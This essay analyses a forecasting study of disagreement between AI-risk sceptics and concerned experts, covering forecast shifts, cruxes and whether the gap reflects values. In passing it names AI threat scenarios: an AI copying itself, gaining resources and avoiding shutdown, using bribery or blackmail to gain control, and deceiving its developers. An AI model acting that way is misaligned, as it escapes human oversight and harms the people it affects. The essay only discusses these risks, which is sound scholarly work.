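Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be "a relevant level of understanding that is deeper than being able to summarize" the other side's arguments, and that it may take longer to reach. In discussing the survey, they call it moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, but in their conclusion they call the evidence strong. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The study makes it hard to believe Alexander's suspicion that the sceptics had simply never heard the case for concern,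 but it doesn't show that either side could have passed as the other.

### How far the forecasts moved

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Nearly all of the movement came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so there is little basis for saying they became more worried.

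Much of the concerned group's movement had little to do with the sceptics. Six people lowered their forecasts, and at most a couple of them seem to have done so because of an argument. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the study, and politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six gave this as a reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had come to think it more likely that AI would take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

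People who join adversarial collaborations often don't change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists in such projects can usually run a new study together, but the people in the 2023 study could only read, talk and forecast. They couldn't observe how AI would behave in 2060, so two months of discussion was perhaps never likely to close a gap of 25 percentage points.

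### The cruxes they found

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether an evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can make effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The researchers named it after ARC Evals, now METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the median pair of participants' gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

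The table compares this question with some of the others. Each figure is a separate group median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Sceptics: chance of yes | Concerned forecast of catastrophe, if yes / if no | Sceptical forecast of catastrophe, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
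| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Most people who thought about it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
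| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The sceptics would raise their median forecast tenfold if the evaluators found these abilities, but they thought that only 1% likely. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where nobody has found them by 2030. The concerned group would then be a little less worried, because AI would have gone through years of further progress without showing these abilities.

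Concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. One would have raised a 35% forecast by ten points, because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Another would have been slightly less worried, because it would mean that people were testing AI well enough to catch the problem. Still, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its quick and longer versions. For some pairs it was much better than the median result suggests. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, thought the finding 55% likely, and Flint, a sceptic at 1.1%, thought it 1% likely. With the compromise probability described two sections earlier, their gap of about 29 points should shrink to about 24.

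Each group cared most about whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned participants and superforecasters for the sceptics. If people whose judgement they trusted became more or less worried, participants would presumably take it as a sign that something important had probably happened, rather than simply copy them.

This didn't work between the sceptics and the concerned participants. The median sceptic would not have moved if the alignment researchers had halved their estimates. "They seem to think very differently to me", one sceptic explained. For the median pair on this question, learning the answer would widen the gap from 30 points to about 33, because the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, which would make the concerned participant more worried.

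Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. For six questions, learning the answer would not have changed the median person's view in either group. Two of these were whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before their release. Many participants saw no clear link between economic growth and AI risk, and did not find 4% growth very surprising.

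The two groups disagreed sharply about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median probability was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some saw it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, others as evidence that very powerful AI had arrived. Growth above 15% would therefore resolve their disagreement about the economy but not about what that growth meant for the risk of catastrophe.

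All of these numbers are shaky. In the ten-minute round, the concerned group considered two growing disasters caused by AI one of the worst possible signs, with a median forecast of 37% if they happened, up from its starting forecast. When people spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median fell to 17%, below where they had started. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. With so few participants, the researchers also could not reliably rank many questions above others.

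The study also provides some evidence that people can't predict how their own forecasts will change. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three of them then lowered theirs during the study because of the political response to AI.

### Where the two sides still differed

Although the groups differed in their forecasts of catastrophe, both thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

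The two groups disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics a median of 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

Sceptics offered several reasons for a delay of centuries. AI might do 95% of mental work and still need people for some important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars. It might lack the physical skills needed to gain power over the material world. People might also decide not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic thought this was 20% likely by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought it was 4% likely. Concerned participants replied that AI could act through computers, or through people it had bribed or blackmailed, before good robots existed. They also expected that AI as capable as people would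 speed up AI research and soon lead to far more capable systems.

The two sides also disagreed about what goals AI would have. Sceptics thought that AI could have a huge range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would find that high. Concerned participants answered that an AI would not need to hate people to kill them, because almost any ambitious goal would give it a reason to take resources that people need or to remove people who might interfere.

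These disputes reflected a difference in how far the two groups trusted arguments with many steps. Blake, a sceptic, said, "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory." Both groups thought a theoretical solution to alignment was 5% likely by 2030, but such a solution would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments for disaster seem to have distrusted theoretical solutions too.

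The groups also started from opposite assumptions about what needs explaining. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so extinction within a lifetime would require a long chain of unlikely events. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than humans. Teshi, one of the concerned participants, said that sceptics multiply the chances of each step towards extinction and get a low probability of extinction, while concerned people multiply the chances of each step towards survival and get a low probability of survival.

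The arithmetic in both calculations is correct, but both are open to Shapira's objection to Hanson that the steps are not independent. Both can also mislead if someone lists only the steps on one path and forgets that other paths lead to the same outcome. The study did not ask each side to write out the other's chain and put numbers on it, which might have helped.

### A thousand years instead of a century

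The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, as a participant had suggested. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or lowering average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
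| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.) Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that much of the disagreement is about timing.

The groups' forecasts are closer here partly because of timing, but the wider set of outcomes also explains much of the change. Even before 2100, the two medians for this wider set are less than five times apart, compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. Combining the outcomes makes the groups look more alike than they are, because they were not always worried about the same things. The concerned median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, against 0.02% for the sceptics. For a large fall in well-being because people misuse AI, the sceptics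 were more worried, at 4% against 2%.

### Who took part, and what counted as a catastrophe

The study's 22 participants are too few to represent AI risk sceptics and concerned experts in general. The researchers chose people whose views were far apart, which left out anyone in the middle, and who were good at discussing those views. This made sense for a study of strong disagreement, but it means the size of the gap between the groups mostly reflects whom the researchers invited.

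A more serious problem is that the groups differed in profession as well as opinion. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while all of the concerned participants were subject experts. Superforecasters build their records largely on questions that resolve within a couple of years, where it usually helps to assume slow change. Their distrust of long theoretical arguments may come more from their forecasting habits than from their scepticism about AI risk. Machine-learning researchers who doubt AI risk might have given quite different reasons and found different cruxes. Open Philanthropy helped choose the concerned group, which may have favoured one version of the case for concern.

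The strict definition of catastrophe also matters, because a collapse had to last a million years to count. The definition excluded cases where AI killed 90% of humanity but the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, and cases where it took permanent control but left people alive and reasonably prosperous. Some of the sceptics' confidence might therefore have come from how hard it would be to kill the last few million people.

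To check whether the definition of existential catastrophe explained the disagreement, the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned experts and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' forecast was ten times their initial forecast of existential catastrophe, so the definition did matter to them. But the gap between the groups widened in percentage points, and most of the disagreement would have remained under a looser definition.

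The question about AI displacing humans has a different fault, which is that it leaves unclear what counts as displacement. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether it covers people who follow the advice of AI systems that truly serve their interests, or who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Some participants did not regard displacement as necessarily bad. The medians may therefore differ by 405 years partly because participants imagined different outcomes. The reader suggested asking instead when AI would be as far ahead of present-day humans as humans are ahead of field mice, which would at least separate how capable AI is from who is in charge.

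### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results of the 2022 tournament, after 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

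Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. These overall results give little reason to give the concerned side more credit on catastrophe as well. However, the questions ranged from AI to the price of hydrogen, so someone who understood AI well could have lost their advantage on clean energy, where forecasters expected too much progress. A comparison limited to the AI questions would be more relevant, but there were very few of them.

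Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, and some would do little to settle the dispute whatever the answer. One asked whether AI would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems. The sceptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did, but each group forecast that a yes would leave its estimate of AI risk close to 0.1% for the sceptics and at about 20% for the concerned group.

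They might answer differently today. These were ten-minute forecasts, and the question covered only whether AI would succeed by 2030. Success years before the deadline would be stronger evidence of rapid progress than knowing only that AI had met it.

The evaluators' question, the best of the cruxes, appears to be still unresolved in December 2026. A positive answer requires all three abilities to be shown in the real world or in a close simulation, so a model that escapes a weak test environment would not be enough. The wording could easily leave sceptics and concerned people arguing about whether the crux had come true. Copying a small model to a rented server is much easier than finding somewhere to run a frontier model that needs specialised hardware, and the question lets each evaluator decide what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel has to work out what most of them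 believe.

The question of whether AI would forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters has become more contested. In February 2026 the institute published a survey asking superforecasters when AI would beat their benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report was far less bullish than the institute's summary of it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. Who is right hardly matters to the dispute about catastrophe, because this question would close less than 1% of the disagreement for the middle pair.

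The five alignment researchers have until 2030 to halve their estimates. Paul Christiano, who is one of them, shows little sign of doing so, judging by the 50% estimate mentioned in the previous section. If fewer than three of the five do so, the concerned group's forecasts imply that it should become more worried, while the sceptics do not expect to change their views.

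## Deciding whether the remaining disagreement is about values

By the end of the 2023 study, concerned people and sceptics could summarise each other's arguments fairly well, but their forecasts still differed by a factor of about 170. Two people can understand each other perfectly, share the same values and still give very different forecasts, so this gap doesn't show that the two groups want different things.

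### Why people who understand each other may still disagree

One reason is that they started from different probabilities. Suppose a concerned person puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both read a report of an AI system deceiving its developers, and they agree that such a report is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each should multiply their odds by five. The concerned person's odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%, and the sceptic's probability rises to about 0.5%. They interpreted the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

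Starting probabilities depend partly on what a person thinks needs explaining. Rosenberg and colleagues report that both groups in the 2023 study accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For one group it was that AI will kill off a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and for the other it was that humans will keep surviving alongside something smarter.

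People may also have evidence they can't put into words, such as a feeling for how AI systems go wrong that comes from years of training them. An ideological Turing test would miss this evidence, because the person's own text would leave it out too.

Others follow the same argument but give it different weight. One sceptic in the study quoted a researcher who said that most fields can check their theories by observation or mathematics, but "with AI risk, neither of these are available." The sceptic took this as a reason not to rely much on theories about AI risk. A concerned person could agree with the remark and still think that careful reasoning is the best guide available.

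Someone who can't judge the technical arguments may defer to people they trust. Such a person could recite both cases accurately and still take their forecast from a friend who works on AI. This can be reasonable, but two people with different friends will then disagree, and neither can fully explain why.

Disagreements that involve motivated reasoning are harder to classify. An employee of an AI company has reasons to hope that AI is safe, and someone who has spent a career warning about it may not want to have been wrong. Their wishes affect their forecasts, but they still disagree about a matter of fact. Because evidence hardly moves them, an observer could easily mistake their disagreement for one about values.

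Personality might also contribute, though the evidence consists only of impressions of 22 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics were more likely to finish tasks on time, and some early reviewers of its report guessed that concerned participants were more open to new experiences.

### How much a double pass should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a disagreement is mainly caused by misunderstanding, a 20% chance that it is mainly caused by values, and a 40% chance that it is mainly caused by some other difference in belief, such as different starting probabilities. Both sides then pass a demanding ideological Turing test. The observer thinks the chance of both passing was 20% if they misunderstood each other, since they could have been lucky or memorised answers, and 70% in either of the other two cases.

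To update, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a double pass, then divides by the total, which is 50%.

| Main cause | Before the test | Chance of a double pass | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 40% | 20% | 8% | 16% |
| Values | 20% | 70% | 14% | 28% |
| Other differences of belief | 40% | 70% | 28% | 56% |

Before the test, a difference in values was half as likely as misunderstanding to explain the disagreement, and now it is nearly twice as likely. Other differences of belief were twice as likely as values before the test and still are. In this example, people who differ in values imitate each other as well as people who differ in starting probabilities do, so their success can't show which way they differ.

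A better test would not solve this problem. Even if people who misunderstood each other could never pass, a pass would raise the probability that the disagreement is about values to only 33%, and the probability that it comes from other differences of belief to 67%. An easier test, which people who misunderstood each other passed 60% of the time, would be worse, leaving the probability for values at 21%, hardly above where it started.

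These numbers are invented, and most real disagreements have several causes at once. An observer who began with values at 40% and other differences of belief at 20% would end with values at 56%, but only because they already thought values more likely. It may also be harder to imitate someone with very different values than someone with different forecasts. With the original starting probabilities, if people who differ in values had a 50% chance of a double pass, values would end at 22% and other differences of belief at 61%, so the pass would be evidence for other differences of belief over values.

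### What full understanding would require

Someone who still attributes the disagreement to misunderstanding can reply that the two sides passed the ideological Turing test without really understanding each other. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as understanding.

As a reader told Caplan on Econlib, people can parrot an argument without understanding it, and they also have to grasp their opponent's premises on the opponent's own terms. Predicting how the other side will respond to new evidence is harder to do without that understanding. But someone could still learn to do it, as a pollster predicts votes, without seeing why the responses make sense to the people who give them.

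In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon describes a kind of understanding that is more demanding than the automatic empathy that lets people recognise fear or anger in a face. It means re-enacting another person's thinking by imaginatively taking on their beliefs and desires and setting one's own aside. For example, suppose someone wants bread and believes that the supermarket Waitrose is the best place nearby to get it. An observer who imagines having the same desire and belief will see that going there is sensible.

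A concerned person could try this with a superforecaster who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. They would imagine that they had made hundreds of forecasts, usually done well by expecting slow change, and seen many confident theories fail. After that experience, 0.1% may seem sensible. The superforecaster could in turn imagine watching AI systems repeatedly do things that colleagues had said were decades away.

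Hannon points out that people can understand each other in this way and still disagree. He also thinks that understanding someone's choice includes seeing what they find good about it. An imitation that covers only a sceptic's technical arguments might therefore miss a value, such as the importance they place on curing diseases soon.

Hannon recommends Caplan's test as a useful but imperfect way to check whether someone has succeeded. He also accepts that it may be impossible to imagine being someone with drastically different experiences. He adds that people who can't make sense of a view tend to conclude that it makes no sense, when they may have failed to imagine it properly, and that people sometimes don't know why they believe what they do. An imitator could therefore reproduce everything a sceptic would say about AI and still miss the cause of the sceptic's doubts.

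An imitator should not have to be as impressed by a view's arguments as its believers are to count as fully understanding it. If that were required, hardly anyone could fully understand a view and reject it. Misunderstanding would then explain every disagreement by definition, and no test could show otherwise. Even so, understanding a view may bring some sympathy for it. Hannon notes that it is hard to keep empathizing with someone without coming to regard their perspective as partly appropriate, which fits Gamba and colleagues' finding that students often moved towards the side they had been told to argue for.

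A more useful standard is that people should know which argument the other side finds most convincing, find it somewhat persuasive themselves, and be able to predict fairly well what would strengthen or weaken it. If they meet this standard and still reject the other side's view, misunderstanding is probably not the reason.

### Disagreements that argument may not settle

Some philosophers doubt that argument can settle every disagreement between people who understand each other. Fogelin (2005, reprinted from 1985) begins *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* with ordinary arguments, in which people share many beliefs and preferences and agree on how to settle what they dispute. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples last year can look it up. If one of them won't trust official record books at all, there is little point in continuing the argument.

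A disagreement is deep, in Fogelin's sense, when it comes from a clash between the underlying principles each side uses to judge arguments. Both sides can be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and can agree on all the relevant facts. He gives the example of racial quotas in affirmative action. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that social groups can have them too. Fogelin could see no rational way to decide between these assumptions. Stating them openly doesn't help much, because each belongs to a system of beliefs and practices that support one another.

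Fogelin's examples are moral, but he says in a note that he has concentrated on conflicts between systems of belief, and that differences in preferences can also produce deep disagreements. A lasting disagreement therefore need not be about values. Two people could want all the same things and still be unable to settle a dispute by argument, for example about whether a long theoretical case can ever justify a 20% forecast.

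Fogelin thinks that appeals to facts cannot settle deep disagreements. At least part of the dispute about AI risk does not seem to be deep in this sense. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics who doubted theoretical arguments would still change their forecasts after real-world demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities. Cotra and Erdil have changed their forecasts a lot because AI progressed faster than they expected.

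Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two interpretations of Fogelin's account of deep disagreement. Rational argument is impossible either because of the nature of certain principles or because the two sides have too little common ground. The second interpretation makes depth a matter of degree. People who argue about AI risk have a lot of common ground, since they state their views as probabilities, accept many of the same experiments and can often agree on what would change their minds.

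The hardest part of the disagreement to settle is probably how far to trust theoretical arguments, but people could look for evidence in forecasting track records. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to find out whether the two groups differ in the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more or less accurate forecasts. If one attitude toward theoretical arguments led to clearly better forecasts on many subjects, both sides would have a reason to adopt it. The questions would have to resemble AI risk, though, because success in predicting next year's elections may not carry over to an unprecedented technology.

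### Whether a persuasive view is more likely to be true

Caplan would draw a different lesson from both sides passing the test, because he considers a view more likely to be true if people who learn to explain it nearly always accept it. His example of such a view was free trade. The idea is reasonable, because people who study a false view closely are more likely to notice what is wrong with it.

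But people choose what to study, and they are more likely to study views that already appeal to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Caplan's criterion would count this in favour of concern, but it may only mean that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Similarly, readers of Caplan's post on Econlib pointed out that most libertarians used to hold some other view and had to be convinced. People who learned the libertarian arguments and remained unconvinced don't call themselves libertarians, so nobody counts them.

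It would be better to ask people for their views before and after they hear the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of this kind from a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out Soares's arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

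| How much they had heard about the arguments before | People | Moved up | Stayed in the same range | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The one remaining person had not heard of the arguments before and moved up. Overall, 61% of people stayed in the same range, and the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

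The study is a poor test of Caplan's criterion, even though the newcomers' response might seem to favour concern. Nobody checked whether the newcomers could explain Soares's case afterwards, or the sceptical one. A sceptical speaker might have moved them just as far in the other direction. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 57% of those surveyed already put the chance at 40% or more. Soares co-wrote the study of his own event, and he and Kestin acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after the talk.

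The more experienced people are more relevant to disagreements that remain once people understand the arguments. Of the 42 who had heard a great deal or called themselves experts, 32 stayed in the same range, though some may have moved within it, since the middle ranges were 20 points wide. Two of the ten experts moved down, which is too few to show a trend. Overall, an hour of discussion seems to move informed people very little. Most of them had presumably heard the main arguments already and had no new reason to change their minds, so this isn't a sign that they differ in values.

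To test Caplan's claim properly, researchers could recruit people with no opinion about AI risk and have them spend equal time learning both sides. After checking that each person could pass as a holder of either view, they would ask which view that person accepted. Even a clear result would not be conclusive, because people may accept a view for being simple or exciting, and they can't check a forecast about 2100 against experience the way they can check a claim about trade.

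### Asking about the forecast and the acceptable risk separately

The ideological Turing test can't separate values from other differences of belief, but an organiser can do so with a few direct questions. The organiser first chooses a specific policy, such as a ten-year worldwide halt to training more capable AI, and asks each person:

1. What is the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if there is no halt?
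2. How high would that chance have to be for you to support the halt?
3. Suppose you came to accept the other person's forecast. Would you support the halt then?

Here are three invented pairs. In each pair, the first person supports the halt and the second opposes it.

| Pair | Their forecasts | They would halt above | What they would support at the other's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Omar | 20% and 0.1% | 1% and 1% | Ines would continue, Omar would halt |
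| Marta and Theo | 5% and 5% | 1% and 20% | Marta would halt, Theo would continue |
| Lena and Hugo | 20% and 0.1% | 1% and 50% | Both would continue |

Someone who heard only their policies could not tell these pairs apart. Ines and Omar disagree in their beliefs, because each would adopt the other's policy if they accepted the other's forecast. Marta and Theo already have the same forecast, so they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Lena and Hugo disagree about both the forecast and the acceptable risk. If Lena accepted Hugo's forecast, they would agree to continue, but if Hugo accepted hers, they would still disagree about the halt.

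Marta and Theo could search for a double crux for years without success, because a discovery could bring them to agree only if it moved their shared forecast below 1% or above 20%. If they learned something that doubled the forecast to 10%, Marta would still want to halt and Theo would still want to continue. They should not count on a rise to above 20%, because their present 5% has to be the average of the forecasts they might end up with, weighted by likelihood. The chance of reaching 20% or more therefore can't be higher than 5/20, or 25%. They would probably do better to bargain, for instance by agreeing to continue under strict conditions.

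However, their thresholds may depend on beliefs as well as values, and evidence could change those beliefs. Theo may accept a 20% risk because he thinks AI will cure most diseases, because he expects other countries to ignore the halt, or because he thinks people will probably die out from a pandemic or a nuclear war unless AI helps prevent it.

The organiser can deal with this by repeating the second question under fixed assumptions, such as that every country obeys the halt, that it delays new medicines by ten years, and that it leaves other dangers unchanged. If Theo's threshold falls from 20% to 2%, most of his difference with Marta was about facts. If it stays at 20%, the organiser can ask how much he cares about people not yet born, or whether he thinks anyone may risk other people's lives without their consent.

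Asking only about outcomes by 2100 can also hide a value disagreement. The 2023 sceptics thought bad outcomes over the next thousand years were nearly as likely as the concerned group did, but put most of that probability after 2100. Two people with those forecasts might disagree about policy because one of them cares less about the distant future.

People may also choose a risk threshold that justifies the policy they already prefer. To make this less likely, the organiser could ask about acceptable risk before mentioning forecasts, and ask about several policies with different drawbacks. When someone says they would accept a very small risk, such as 0.01%, the organiser should restate it as one chance in ten thousand of killing everyone and ask whether they would still accept it.

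The answers can help distinguish a difference in values from other differences of belief, which the double pass could not do. Take the observer left with misunderstanding at 16%, values at 28% and other differences of belief at 56%. Suppose people who differ mainly in values have a 10% chance of answering like Ines and Omar, each saying they would switch policies if they accepted the other's forecast, and everyone else has an 80% chance. If both people say they would switch, values fall to 5% and other differences of belief rise to 74%. Otherwise, values rise to 64% and other differences of belief fall to 28%.

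### Evidence from people who argue about AI risk

Some of the 2023 sceptics sounded more like Omar than Theo. The two mentioned in the first section found even a 1% risk too high, and Rosenberg and colleagues quote another who considered the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". If these sceptics came to accept a 20% forecast, they would presumably support strong measures.

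But only a few participants made these remarks, and they did not say what they would give up to reduce the risk. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12%, so a sceptic could find a 1% risk intolerable and still be fairly comfortable with their own estimate. The remarks are also not evidence about the concerned group. If concerned participants would support a halt at a 0.01% risk, the two sides would still disagree about policy even if everyone accepted the sceptics' forecast.

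The sceptics tended to name caution about unlikely disasters among the best arguments for concern, which supports the same conclusion. One wrote that AI's rapid progress and clearly dramatic effects made it "appropriate to adopt a precautionary approach". This would be a strange argument for sceptics to choose if they mainly had a greater tolerance for risk. The evidence is weak, though, because they were asked for the best arguments on the other side, and people can admire an argument without accepting it.

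*Why They Disagree* covers many more people. For the version revised in September 2026, the researchers used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme. The models broke each guest's reasoning into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with other speakers' pessimistic ones, and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs really contradicted each other.

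In each of these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled all the others. The researchers compared how common each type of premise was with how often it was the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
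| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Values accounted for a smaller share of the disagreements than of the conversation, while causal claims and forecasts accounted for a larger share. Optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises within each topic, so the pessimists were not relying more on moral arguments.

One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

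An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* said in its summary that there was no significant disagreement about moral values over existential risk. The revised figures support a more cautious conclusion, since 11% is not negligible. The same method found more value disagreement when guests discussed AI companions, where values accounted for about a third of all disagreements. That debate was small, and values could have made up a larger share of the disagreements than of the premises by chance. But the result suggests that the models can recognise value disagreements when people have them.

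One objection is that podcast guests often don't state their values. The researchers answer that the models also filled in unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the value premises. Two people checked the reasoning the models extracted for a sample of 30 speakers. The researchers also argue that the 2023 study reached the same conclusion after months in which unstated values could have come out. This second answer is weaker because participants spent those months mostly on forecasts and cruxes rather than on how much risk they would accept.

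A larger problem is that the conclusions being compared are often about what will happen. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether people can control AI, so their reasons were, as expected, about causes and forecasts. Values matter more once people discuss what to do. In the same study, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, but Dalio thought governments should treat this as an emergency. Two of their four root disagreements were about values. The podcasts are therefore fairly good evidence of why people's forecasts differ, but much weaker evidence of why they favor different policies.

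Sigal Samuel gives values a larger role in a Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. Samuel was persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares's book, then by people who think AI is a normal technology, and found it hard to take both views seriously at once. Samuel compares this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, but never both. Samuel thinks the two sides have different worldviews, which combine basic assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. A reader who accepts a whole worldview may not notice that it contains a value they would reject.

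This fits the 2023 study, where the groups differed in what evidence they trusted and how quickly they expected the world to change. But values are only one part of a worldview, so people can have different worldviews without differing much in their values. In Samuel's own account, for example, Yudkowsky began by wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and he still thinks it would be desirable, partly because it could help people settle in another solar system before the sun dies. He changed his mind about whether anyone knew how to make it safe. His forecast and preferred policy reversed, but his hopes for the future seem to have stayed much the same.

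People who share a forecast may still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Yudkowsky puts the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Samuel reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would bomb data centres if necessary to stop its development. Some sceptics might support this if they shared Yudkowsky's forecast, while others might reject it at any probability. Asking them would show how much of their opposition depends on the forecast.
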